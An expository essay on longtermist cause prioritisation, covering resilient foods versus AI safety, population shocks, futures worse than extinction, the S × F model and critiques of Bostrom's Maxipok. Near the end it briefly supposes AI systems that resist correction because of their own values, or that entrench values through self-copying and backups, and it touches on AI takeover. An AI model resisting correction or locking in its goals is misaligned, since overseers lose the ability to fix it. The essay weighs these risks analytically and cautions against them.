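Arepo (2025), in *Fruit-picking as an existential risk*, argues that each civilisation uses the resources that are easiest to get, which leaves its successor with a harder task. A single collapse might therefore dramatically reduce the chance of a flourishing future. Arepo concludes that people who care about the long term should treat other catastrophes almost as urgently as extinction. A commenter objected that this conclusion depends on the numbers, because expressing a catastrophe as a fraction of an extinction doesn't show that the fraction is large.

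Simulations have the same limitation. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026) models growth, collapse and recovery over 1,000 years, with 200 runs for each scenario. The number of collapses depends on how fast a civilisation depletes its resources and how much it regains after a collapse. When it regains 15% or less, it goes through three cycles of collapse and recovery, because the smaller resource base soon runs out. Fast depletion and poor recovery produce up to eight cycles, while slow depletion and good recovery prevent collapse. But the rate of recovery is an input to the model, so the results aren't evidence of what it would be after a real collapse.

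No global industrial civilisation has ever collapsed, so there is little historical evidence and estimates rest on individual judgment. Shulman and Thornley cite Ord's estimate that nuclear war carries a one-in-1,000 risk of existential catastrophe over the next century. If the chance of nuclear war is 10%, as in the example, Ord's figure implies that one such war in a hundred would cause an existential catastrophe, half the rate assumed in the example. Other researchers have given much higher figures.

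### Resilient foods and AI safety

Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2022), in *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes*, used weighted losses to compare two causes. Smoke from a full-scale nuclear war could block sunlight for five to ten years. According to one estimate they cite, about 90% of the war's survivors would starve, because the world stores only about half a year's food. Resilient foods, which need little or no sunlight, include mushrooms, seaweed and protein made by bacteria that feed on natural gas.

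Denkenberger and colleagues scored research and planning for these foods by how much of humanity's far-future value they save per dollar, and did the same for AI safety research. A famine could reduce that value without killing everyone if civilisation never recovered, or if the trauma led to global totalitarianism or to worse values that AI later made permanent.

One version of the model used answers from a survey of researchers on global catastrophes, and the other used Sandberg's own estimates. The table shows the average inputs for a full-scale nuclear war and for a smaller disaster that cuts world food production by about 10%.

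| | Survey version | Sandberg's version |
|---|---|---|
| Full-scale nuclear war, chance per year | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Loss of far-future value from the war | 42% | 7% |
| Share of that loss that preparation prevents | 30% | 20% |
| 10% food shortfall, chance per year | 3% | 0.9% |
| Loss of far-future value from the shortfall | 13% | 0.03% |
| Share of that loss that preparation prevents | 30% | 30% |

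The annual benefit for each disaster is the product of its three figures. With the survey's figures, preparation saves about 0.08% of far-future value a year from nuclear war and 0.12% from smaller shortfalls, or 0.2% in total. With Sandberg's, it saves about 0.008% a year, almost all of it from nuclear war. The probability of nuclear war is nearly the same in both versions, so most of the 25-fold difference comes from the weights.

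The AI part of the model treats an AI catastrophe as a total loss and gives it an average probability of about 5%. It assumes that doubling the work of an eventual 500 safety researchers would avert another 3% of that risk. Each new researcher costs $6 million over a career and leads an average of 1.3 others to join. Multiplying the averages gives about 10 microdooms per recruit, close to the earlier straight-line estimate.

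The simulations drew the inputs at random from their ranges up to 32,000 times. The results show how many times as cost-effective resilient foods were, on average, as AI safety research, and how often they came out ahead:

| Money spent on resilient foods | Survey version | Sandberg's version |
|---|---|---|
| The next dollar | 400 times (98%) | 100 times (99%) |
| The average dollar of the whole programme | 20 times (92%) | 10 times (97%) |
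| The last dollar of the programme | 6 times (84%) | 4 times (93%) |

The next dollar spent on resilient foods is so cost-effective largely because they had received less than $1 million, whereas the model assumes $3 billion for AI safety. The last dollar is a fairer comparison, and its advantage is sensitive to the inputs. Raising AI risk to the 10% median of recent surveys would cut one estimate of that advantage from 6 times to about 3, and another from 4 times to about 2.

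The survey is weak evidence for the weights. Only 8 of the 32 researchers replied, and two of those had co-written the paper. Four respondents were affiliated with ALLFED, the organisation that ran the survey and works on resilient foods. The questions also assumed that war would reduce humanity's potential and that preparation would help. Denkenberger and colleagues acknowledge these problems and say that uncertainty about the far future greatly reduces their confidence in the results.

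The survey's average answers also look implausible when projected over a century. A 3% annual chance of a food shortfall that destroys 13% of the future's value implies an expected loss of about a third of that value over 100 years. Shortfalls of about 10% would then be more dangerous than all four risks in the earlier example combined. Sandberg's figures avoid this result, but they are one person's judgment. The comparison shows that resilient foods deserve some funding on a wide range of assumptions, but not whether they deserve more than AI safety.

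If the survey's 42% were right, nuclear war would contribute 4.2 points of expected loss to the example, more than dictatorship does. With Sandberg's 7%, it would contribute 0.7 points.

### Population shocks that last

A disaster could also reduce future value by permanently lowering the population, even if civilisation survived. Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, examine what standard economic models imply about this. They assume that more good lives are always better, regardless of when people live them.

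They measure priority by a ratio:

long-term value ratio = share of current and future lives lost / share of current lives lost.

The denominator comes from the assumption that governments care mainly about people now alive and have already divided their spending to save as many of them as possible. Governments would then have spent more against the deadlier disasters and used up the cheapest ways to prevent them. An extra dollar would therefore reduce the probability of a disaster that kills half of humanity by twice as much as it would reduce the probability of extinction. If that disaster also halved the population forever, the ratio would be 1, the same as for extinction. Preventing extinction for certain would still do twice as much good as preventing the smaller disaster for certain, but a donor's extra dollar would do the same amount of good against either.

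Whether the population recovers depends on how many children the survivors have. Alexandrie and Eden compare three models of a disaster that kills people but leaves land, factories and machines intact:

- In the Malthusian model, natural resources limit the population. The survivors have more land each, grow richer and have more children until the population returns to its old level, so the ratio is below 1.
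- If social norms determine family size, the survivors have as many children as before. A 50% loss stays a 50% loss, and the ratio is 1.
- In the Barro-Becker model, parents weigh children against consumption. Higher wages make children more affordable, but also make the time spent raising them more costly.

With standard values for the Barro-Becker model, the population partly recovers from a disaster that kills less than 13% of people, but after a larger one the loss grows over time. The ratio of long-run loss to initial loss is highest when about 35% of people die. *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, a forum summary of the 2025 version, gives this peak as just under 2.4, which implies a long-run population more than 80% smaller. Alexandrie and Eden conclude only that such amplification is possible.

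Their stronger result concerns disasters that destroy people and capital in equal proportion. If a nuclear war kills half of humanity and destroys half of all factories, each survivor has as much capital as before. Wages and family sizes then stay the same, and the population is permanently halved. A pandemic that killed as many people but left the factories standing could have a very different long-run effect.

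The same reasoning makes some ordinary aid look extremely cost-effective. Saving a life with bed nets costs about $5,000, and adding one person's share of the world's capital costs another $40,000. If doing both permanently raised the population in proportion, and the future held 10²⁴ people, $100 would add 2.75 × 10¹¹ lives, compared with a published estimate of 2 × 10⁸ for biosecurity. Alexandrie and Eden warn against taking the figure literally, since the model would have to remain true for as long as humanity lasts.

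That condition is a serious weakness, because economists mostly consider the Malthusian model irrelevant to modern societies, where fertility fell as incomes rose. It would be even less relevant in the shrinking world that Spears and Geruso (2023) describe in *With a Whimper*. But a civilisation that spread through space could eventually reach limits on energy or territory, and would then refill any territory a disaster emptied. Alexandrie and Eden note that such futures might dominate the expected total because they contain so many people.

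Suppose there is a 10% chance of a resource-limited future with 1,000 times as many people as the alternative. A war that permanently halves the population only in the alternative then reduces the expected number of future lives by about 0.4%, and its ratio is about 0.009 instead of 1. A small credence in recovery can therefore restore most of the priority of preventing extinction, provided the recovery would occur in the largest futures.

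The forum summary adds the practical objection that money spent on pandemic preparedness lowers the chance of mild, severe and extinction-level pandemics at once, so nobody can buy protection against only a 35% disaster. The same is true of money meant to prevent extinction. This overlap makes the real differences between programmes smaller than the ratios suggest, but it doesn't show which programme is best.

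### Futures worse than extinction

A future worse than extinction loses more than 100% of the value of a surviving future. Suppose the example also includes a 1% chance of a future as bad as a surviving one is good. That future would lose 200%, so a 1% chance of it adds 2 points of expected loss, as much as the 2% chance of extinction. If the future were ten times as bad, the same chance would add 11 points, almost as much as the other four dangers together. Counting catastrophes would give 1 point in both cases.

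The value of such a future is far from zero, so it counts as survival under MacAskill and Trammell's threshold and lowers F instead of S. If such futures are likely enough, F falls below zero, and preventing extinction lowers the expected value of the future. A rise of one percentage point in S adds 0.004 to that expected value when F is 0.40 but subtracts 0.001 when F is −0.10. MacAskill and Trammell assume that F is positive.

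One argument for a positive F is that many people want others to live well, while hardly anyone wants suffering for its own sake. A civilisation that used advanced AI to create as much as possible of what it valued would therefore be much more likely to aim at good lives than at misery. Suffering would mostly be a by-product, and deliberate effort should produce far more of its target than accident produces of anything else. Even a modest chance of a deliberate effort to create good lives could then outweigh many mediocre or somewhat bad futures.

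Suffering that is only a by-product can still be enormous. People keep billions of farm animals in poor conditions without wanting them to suffer. Future people could take farmed or wild animals to other planets, create conscious software that suffers as it works, or oppress alien civilisations. F depends on how likely and how bad these futures are. If 90% of surviving futures are worth 0.5 and the other 10% are bad, F is negative only if the bad ones average below −4.5, more than four times as bad as the best feasible future is good.

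Someone who gives suffering much more weight than happiness could accept a figure that low. Some people would not accept a week of the worst possible torture for any amount of later happiness, and infer that no number of good lives can outweigh such suffering. A common reply is that everyone accepts tiny risks of terrible harm for small benefits, for example by driving to a restaurant. But the harm risked by driving is usually an early death, which takes away good experiences, so the example may not settle the case of torture. The view that good lives can't outweigh such suffering also doesn't fit the scale of future value, which requires some gamble between the best and worst futures to be exactly as good as extinction.

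Even a very pessimistic view of human effects on animals doesn't show that human extinction would be better. If only humans died out, wild animals would remain, and many may suffer more than they flourish. Humans may be the only species that could ever help them. Whether extinction would be better therefore depends on what would follow it, including any later civilisation on Earth or from elsewhere.

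Uncertainty about whether F is positive or negative reduces the value of preventing extinction but does not necessarily make it negative. If a funder assigns 80% probability to an F of 0.40 and 20% to an F of −0.40, the expected F is 0.24. If the two catastrophes in the original example still leave nothing of value, Project A's gain falls from 0.0038 to 0.0023. Project C still gains 0.00855 if it raises F by 0.01 in either case, because an increase of that size is worth the same whether F is positive or negative.

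## Improvements in the quality of the future

Projects like C, which improve the future without preventing a catastrophe, deserve funding only if people can raise F at a reasonable cost and in a way that lasts.

### Surviving and Flourishing

MacAskill and Trammell call the two factors Surviving (S) and Flourishing (F) and derive their product, S × F, in an essay for Forethought.

Their definition of existential catastrophe covers only outcomes worth almost nothing, so nearly all the expected value comes from futures that avoid one this century. Let S be the chance that humanity avoids one this century, L the chance that it then survives the centuries after that, and F the expected value of a future in which it survives both periods. A civilisation that dies out later achieves very little compared with one that lasts a billion years, so the expected value is about S × L × F.

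MacAskill and Trammell assume that nobody today can change L, so it is the same whichever project a funder chooses. Multiplying every option by the same number doesn't change their ranking, so they drop L, which leaves S × F. They also assume that F is positive. They admit that people probably can affect L a little, but expect this to strengthen the case for work on F, because preparing for later dangers has more in common with improving civilisation than with stopping this century's catastrophes.

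If a project changes S by ΔS and F by ΔF, the gain is

F × ΔS + S × ΔF + ΔS × ΔF.

The last term is negligible when both changes are small. Raising S by one percentage point is therefore worth F, and raising F by one percentage point is worth S.

### Percentage points or shares of the shortfall

The choice between absolute and relative scores also applies to the two shortfalls, 1 − S and 1 − F. Suppose S is 80% and F is 10%, which MacAskill (2025) describes in *Introducing Better Futures* as close to his own views. The expected value of the future is then S × F, or 0.08. Raising S by one percentage point increases it to 0.081, while raising F by one percentage point increases it to 0.088, a gain eight times as large.

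MacAskill and Trammell prefer to compare equal shares of the two shortfalls, because Cotton-Barratt's formula for scale, tractability and neglectedness measures progress by the share of a problem solved. Removing a share k of existential risk raises S by k(1 − S) and adds kF(1 − S) to expected value. Removing the same share of the shortfall in F adds kS(1 − F). The ratio of the two gains is

S(1 − F) / (F(1 − S)),

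which is 0.72 / 0.02 = 36 when S is 80% and F is 10%. Eliminating existential risk would add 2% of the value of the best feasible future, while raising F to its ceiling would add 72%. As MacAskill points out, raising F from 10% to just 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating existential risk entirely.

| S | F | Value of a point of F, relative to a point of S | Gain from eliminating existential risk | Gain from raising F to 100% | Ratio of the two gains |
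|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 1.3 | 17.5% | 32.5% | 1.9 |
| 85.5% | 40% | 2.1 | 5.8% | 51.3% | 8.8 |
| 80% | 10% | 8 | 2% | 72% | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 19 | 0.25% | 90.25% | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 99 | 0.01% | 98.01% | 9,801 |

The rows for 65%, 95% and 99% survival span the range that MacAskill and Trammell consider reasonable, and the row for 85.5% corresponds to the example with Projects A, B and C.

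Comparing equal percentage reductions in the shortfalls of S and F makes sense only if they are about equally hard to achieve, and there is little reason to expect that. When S is 80% and F is 10%, 1% of existential risk is 0.2 percentage points, while 1% of the shortfall in F is 0.9 points. The shortfall in F also combines very different failures, such as cruel governments, mistaken moral beliefs and galaxies that nobody puts to good use, so a project that fixes one of them may remove only a small part of the total. The maximum for F is also nearly unattainable by definition, while many people think S is already near its maximum.

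The ratio also depends on how good people think the best feasible future is. If it turns out to be twice as good as they thought, F falls from 10% to 5% and the ratio rises from 36 to 76, though no project has become more useful. A project that would have raised F by one point now raises it by half a point, and so removes 0.53% of the shortfall instead of 1.11%. The higher ratio and the smaller percentage cancel out, so the project is still worth eight times as much as a one-point increase in S.

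A funder can avoid the problem by asking how much F would have to rise to add as much expected value as a particular project. With S at 80% and F at 10%, removing 1% of existential risk adds 0.0002 to expected value, the same as raising F by 0.025 percentage points. The funder then needs to know which of the two costs less, which can't be worked out from either the 8 or the 36.

MacAskill and Trammell think the shortfall in F is a problem on the order of 100 times as large as existential risk, once they allow for their uncertainty. In a footnote to his collected essay series *Better Futures* (2025), MacAskill adds that the expected ratio may be higher than the median one, because the extreme ratios have some chance of being right. But an average of ratios is misleading, because cases with a tiny F dominate it, while most of the expected value of survival comes from cases where F is high.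 Suppose the three pairs in MacAskill and Trammell's range are equally likely, and the best feasible future is equally good in each case. The ratios then average about 3,400. However, raising F to its ceiling gains 73.6% on average and eliminating existential risk gains 5.9%, so the ratio of the average gains is only about 12. A funder who weighs outcomes by probability should use this second ratio.

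In the forum debates that followed the essays, some readers thought S was far from its ceiling. One critic argued that the people who have studied AI alignment longest are the most pessimistic, and that nobody who looks at the problem in detail can defend a risk below 10%. MacAskill replied that his illustration already assumes a 20% risk. Because he puts F at 10% or less, F has more room to rise than S unless existential risk is above 90%. But this advantage shrinks quickly as the risk grows. With F at 10%, its largest possible proportional increase is 36 times that of S at a 20% risk, 9 times at 50% and 2.25 times at 80%.

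### When saved worlds are worse than average

S × F assumes that the quality of the future is independent of the danger humanity faces now. MacAskill and Trammell doubt this, following an argument Trammell published in 2018. A world that needs saving is probably badly run in other ways, so its future may be worse than average.

In their example, the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. If it is well run, F is 19% and existential risk is 2%. If it is badly run, F is 1% and the risk is 38%. Average F is then 10% and average risk is 20%. Now suppose someone learns that a catastrophe would have happened if a project hadn't prevented it. A catastrophe is 19 times as likely in a badly run world, so the probability that the world is badly run rises from 50% to 95%. Expected F falls to

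0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 19% = 1.9%.

A one-point rise in S is therefore worth only about a fifth of what the simple product implies.

This result assumes that the project prevents the same share of catastrophes in both kinds of world. If it prevents one catastrophe in twenty, it cuts the risk by 1.9 percentage points in the badly run world and 0.1 points in the well-run one, an average of one point, and adds 0.00019 to expected value. A project that cut the risk by a full point in each world would add 0.001, as the simple product implies. Two projects with the same average δ can therefore differ fivefold in value. A testing method that catches a fixed share of dangerous AI systems reduces risk mostly in badly run worlds. Removing one particular danger that is equally likely in both worlds reduces risk equally in each, so its value is not lowered in this way.

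A prevented catastrophe also suggests that the risk per year is high, which would make humanity less likely to survive later centuries. High-risk worlds might contain more threats and more suffering, and MacAskill and Trammell note that F could be negative in those worlds even if it is positive on average.

MacAskill and Trammell concede that the link could also run the other way. Nobody knows how much capability the best possible algorithms could get from a given amount of computing power. If the limit is very high, AI will become dangerous faster, which makes a takeover more likely, but the same computing power could also support a far better future. Preventing a takeover would then be a sign that F is higher than expected. They find this less convincing than the argument about badly run worlds, because they are unsure how strong the two correlations are, but they call the question debatable.

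### Neglect and difficulty

MacAskill and Trammell guess that work on F is 10 to 100 times as neglected as work on S. Most people don't want to die, so they will probably give existential risk more attention as the danger becomes clearer. Judging by the value of a statistical life, Americans would pay more than $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that killed them all. Hardly anyone cares as much about putting resources outside the solar system to their best use. Even popular causes can contain neglected problems. For example, many people work against autocracy, but very few work on preventing AI-enabled military coups.

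The same indifference makes F harder to improve. Persuading people to care about distant galaxies is harder than showing people who already fear death how large a danger is. Some people will resist, for example because they benefit from denying AI systems rights. A foundation can stockpile protective equipment or fund alignment research on its own, but rules about AI rights or space usually need governments to agree. Some of these questions will come up only after AI has become much more capable, when AI systems may do most of the work on them and earlier efforts may be irrelevant. New fields also take years to build, so MacAskill and Trammell think this work is more promising if human-level AI is at least three years away.

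They estimate that work on F is 10 to 100 times less tractable than work on S, which roughly cancels the advantage of F being more neglected, and they call this their least certain figure. They doubt that the gap is larger, because extremely intractable problems are rare. If doubling the resources for a typical problem solves a tenth of it, a problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources, for the same progress. They are also encouraged by the history of AI safety. A decade ago they thought the field close to hopeless, with almost nowhere to work or donate, and it now has dozens of organisations. That growth shows that a neglected field can develop ways to use money and people, but it doesn't show how much the field has lowered the risk.

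Taken literally, a scale ratio of 100, with neglectedness and tractability cancelling out, would make an extra dollar for F about 100 times as valuable as one for S. MacAskill and Trammell claim only that work on F is at least comparable in value, and MacAskill says he would claim more if not for tractability. This caution seems right, because if the scale ratio is 12 instead of 100, and work on F is 10 times as neglected but only a hundredth as tractable, an extra dollar for F is worth only 1.2 times as much.

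### Bostrom's rule and its critics

Bostrom suggested that anyone who wants to do the most good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He called this rule Maxipok. In the S × F model, it amounts to maximising S and ignoring F.

William MacAskill and Guive Assadi argue against the rule in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026). If a project changes S to S′ and F to F′, its total effect on expected value is

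(S′ − S) × F + S′ × (F′ − F).

A project's existential impact is the part of its total effect that comes from the change in S, and its trajectory impact is the part that comes from the change in F. Maxipok is safe to follow when the projects with the greatest total effect also have nearly the greatest existential impact.

Maxipok can fail badly when an action's existential impact and trajectory impact have opposite signs. In one of MacAskill and Assadi's examples, a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1% to zero, but its authoritarian rule would make all future civilisation 5% less valuable. If F is the value of the future without extinction or authoritarian rule, the existential impact is 0.01F and the trajectory impact is −0.05F. Following Maxipok would mean creating the government, even though this would lower expected value by 0.04F.

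Another philosopher objected in the forum discussion that Maxipok is a rule of thumb, as Bostrom himself described it, and so can't be false. It should instead be judged by how often it leads to good decisions compared with other rules that people might adopt. Counterexamples are easy to find, but the critic wanted guidance for finding better projects, and thought MacAskill and Assadi hadn't shown that following their suggestions would work better in practice. MacAskill and Assadi propose replacing Maxipok with a focus on "grand challenges", events where people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. To apply this rule, a funder must estimate effects on F, which are even harder to measure than effects on S.

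A simple rule also helps people cooperate. One commenter thought that the United States, China and Russia might agree not to end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values or institutions to make permanent. Tremlett (2025), in *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, asked whether any way of improving the future has as much moral support as preventing extinction. MacAskill's answer to such worries is to aim for what he calls viatopia, a state in which existential risk is low, many moral views can flourish and people make major decisions after careful reflection. People could support this aim even if they disagree about what should come afterward.

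### Whether F could already be high

Ignoring F would do little harm if nearly every future were either almost worthless or almost as good as possible, and no project could produce anything in between. F would then be close to its maximum. For example, if S is 80% and F is 90%, removing a given share of the shortfall in F does less than half as much good as removing the same share of existential risk.

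The critic who thought AI risk was high expected a nearly ideal future if people solve alignment, because most people would want one if they had long enough to think about it. If people fail, the critic expected everyone to die. Another commenter asked whose idea of an ideal future the aligned system would serve, since alignment researchers have mostly put off that question.

Bostrom's own reason was that civilisations that are good enough may gradually approach the best possible path. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator who ruled the world might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid moral arguments for fear of being changed by them. A more optimistic argument is that extra wealth buys less and less personal comfort, so very rich people might spend almost all their remaining resources on moral goals, even if they care about morality only slightly. But MacAskill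 and Assadi point out that those goals may be mistaken. For example, a civilisation could fill the galaxy with temples to a god that doesn't exist. Also, no amount of wealth can satisfy everyone's selfish desires if, for example, they all want to be the richest person alive.

F could also be high if there is a limit to how good a future can be, and a happy civilisation in one solar system comes close to that limit. MacAskill and Assadi doubt that badness has a similar limit, since ten times as many people in torment seems about ten times as bad. Humanity could reach roughly 10²² star systems. If a happy solar system is nearly as good as anything can be, while the worst use of all those stars is more than 10²² times as bad, a one-in-10²² chance of the worst outcome would make survival bad in expectation. A funder who accepted this view would have no reason to follow Maxipok.

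A final possibility is that the best use of resources is at least a thousand times better than almost any likely alternative, so that only futures devoted to it have much value. The evidence is thin, and MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic. In one survey, more than half of the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense, which hints at very large differences. But people judge brightness and weight on a roughly logarithmic scale, and pleasure may work similarly.

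Even if the best use of resources is a thousand times better than the others, different groups may control different parts of space. If groups that choose the best use control 30% of resources and the rest produce almost nothing of value, the future is worth about 0.30, and a project that raises their share to 31% adds a percentage point to F. One commenter objected that if thousands of groups divide space, their differences will average out. Most futures would then be about equally good, and nobody could do much to change the average. The argument is therefore strongest if a few large powers divide space.

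If one civilisation controlled everything, a thousandfold gap would mostly change how outcomes are classified. A future that never adopted the best use would be worth less than 0.1% of the best feasible one, so it would count as an existential catastrophe under MacAskill and Trammell's definition. S would therefore be low and F high, and teaching a civilisation better values would count as reducing existential risk.

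### Better, sooner or longer

In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord compares ways of improving the future by drawing it as a curve. The height of the curve is the value humanity produces each year, and the area under it is the total value of the future. Let v₀ be the height today, vₑ the height just before humanity ends, v̄ the average height and τ the number of years until the end. The total value is then v̄τ.

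| Change | What happens | Value added |
|---|---|---|
| Advancement, with a fixed end date | Progress comes δt years sooner | (vₑ − v₀) × δt |
| Advancement that also brings the end forward | Progress and the end both come δt years sooner | −v₀ × δt |
| Gain | Every future year improves by a fixed amount a | a × τ |
| Enhancement | Every future year improves by a proportion g | g × v̄τ |
| Lower existential risk today | The chance of survival rises by a proportion g | g × v̄τ |

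Suppose that humanity lasts a million years, and that the value of each year soon rises from 1 to 100 and stays there. Advancing progress by one year replaces a year worth 1 with a year worth 100, a gain of 99. Adding an extra year at the end gains 100. But making every year 1% better gains about 1 million, and so does making the whole future 1% longer. Raising the chance of surviving today's risks from 80% to 81% is a proportional rise of 1.25%, so it gains about 1.25 million. (Ord leaves the 80% chance of survival out of these figures, since it scales every gain down equally.)

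Advancing progress by a year is therefore worth about as much as a one-in-a-million proportional rise in the chance of survival, which Ord thinks would be much easier to achieve. Advancing progress may not even be good. If humanity ends on a fixed date, perhaps because of an asteroid, faster progress gives people more time at a high level of development. If a future technology causes the end, faster progress may just bring it forward. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, Ord considers the standard argument for progress undermined because people know so little about which is the case. He suggests studying how progress affects extinction, or speeding up some kinds of progress relative to others.

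A permanent increase in the speed of progress has the same problem. If humanity's end date stays fixed, the increase helps only when the final years are better than average. If the end also comes sooner, humanity reaches the same levels of value but spends less time at each.

Ord's comparison also provides a third way to score S and F. An enhancement and a cut in existential risk are equally valuable if they raise their factors by the same proportion. With S at 80% and F at 10%, raising S to 80.8% or F to 10.1% adds 0.0008 to their product. Improving F therefore looks 1, 8 or 36 times as valuable as improving S, depending on whether the score uses proportional increases, percentage points or shares of the shortfall. All three scores follow from the same two numbers, so anyone who cites one as a reason to fund work on F also needs to say what a typical project achieves on that scale.

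### Whether improvements last

An enhancement in Ord's sense must be a permanent improvement that would never have happened otherwise. If later generations would have made the same change a century from now, making it today adds only a century of benefit. In a future of a million equally valuable years, that is a ten-thousandth of the benefit of a permanent improvement. Ord considers this a serious problem for many proposed enhancements. Preventing an existential catastrophe avoids this problem, because the loss from such a catastrophe is permanent by definition.

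Some people think that the effects of everything short of extinction will eventually fade, even those of world wars and global dictatorships. MacAskill and Assadi point out that this view wouldn't support Maxipok either, because it would support preventing only events that end civilisation altogether. An AI takeover might not be such an event, since it might replace human civilisation with a lasting one run by machines. Funders who accepted this view would therefore have little long-term reason to work on AI alignment.

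MacAskill and Assadi also reject the view itself, and describe two ways values or institutions could become permanent. AI systems could enforce a constitution indefinitely, because they can copy themselves exactly, store backups in many places and check that their goals haven't changed. If distant star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, whoever settles them first might keep them forever. Earlier events could influence both outcomes. For example, a dictator who expected to hold power for only ten years might use that time to secure another twenty, and then use advanced AI to rule permanently.

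Critics in the forum debate doubted that even AI systems could make their values permanent. Systems that keep learning may come to understand their own concepts differently, which would change what their goals mean in practice. A system that sometimes acts at random could also accidentally leave an arrangement meant to last forever.

MacAskill and Assadi think that some permanent lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. That may not be likely enough for a project like C to do more good than Project A. If C's improvement has a probability p of lasting and is otherwise worth nothing in the long run, its expected gain is 0.00855p, which exceeds Project A's gain of 0.0038 only if p is above 44%. "At least as likely as extinction" could mean a few per cent, and C's improvement would also have to survive whatever lock-in occurs. C's supporters therefore need evidence about how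 long this particular change would last, as well as a general argument that lock-in is possible.

### AI work that a risk score misses

Suppose a company can build either of two powerful AI systems that are equally likely to cause a catastrophe. One does whatever its owner wants. The other has what MacAskill calls "good, reflective values" and helps people work out what kind of future they should aim for. The absolute and relative risk reductions from choosing one over the other are both zero. If choosing the second system raises F from 0.40 to 0.45, it adds 0.855 × 0.05 = 0.043, as much as eleven Project As.

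A system with strong values of its own could also be harder to correct if those values turn out to be wrong. In this case, the rise in F would offset a fall in S from 0.855 to 0.76, which is 9.5 percentage points of extra risk. Nobody has measured how an AI system's values would affect F, so a funder should be very reluctant to accept that much risk based on a guess.

Legal rights for AI systems involve a similar trade-off. If future systems can suffer, rights might prevent harm on an enormous scale. But one forum participant warned that digital minds could soon outnumber people, so full political rights might leave humans with almost no power. Another replied that a world full of happy digital minds could still be excellent. Estimates of AI risk can't settle whether that outcome would raise or lower F, because the answer depends on a moral judgment.

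Other projects would delay permanent decisions or spread the power to make them. MacAskill and Assadi suggest treaties that expire unless governments renew them, a temporary ban on claims to resources in space, and institutions that stop any one country or company from controlling advanced AI. MacAskill and Trammell add that governments will soon have to decide who owns the minerals in asteroids, which could set a precedent for much larger claims. Some of this work would also reduce existential risk, but a risk score would not include the benefit of preventing dictatorships too mild to count as existential catastrophes.

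F also covers futures of extreme suffering. In unpublished work described in *Better Futures*, MacAskill estimates that suffering should count about 4 to 10 times as much as happiness after accounting for moral uncertainty. He still suspects that making good futures better is usually the higher priority, because he expects missed opportunities to be more common than deliberate or accidental horrors, and because researchers have struggled to find reliable ways to prevent the horrors. He is far from certain of this. A funder who gives suffering more weight could use the same S × F model and fund work to prevent the worst futures.
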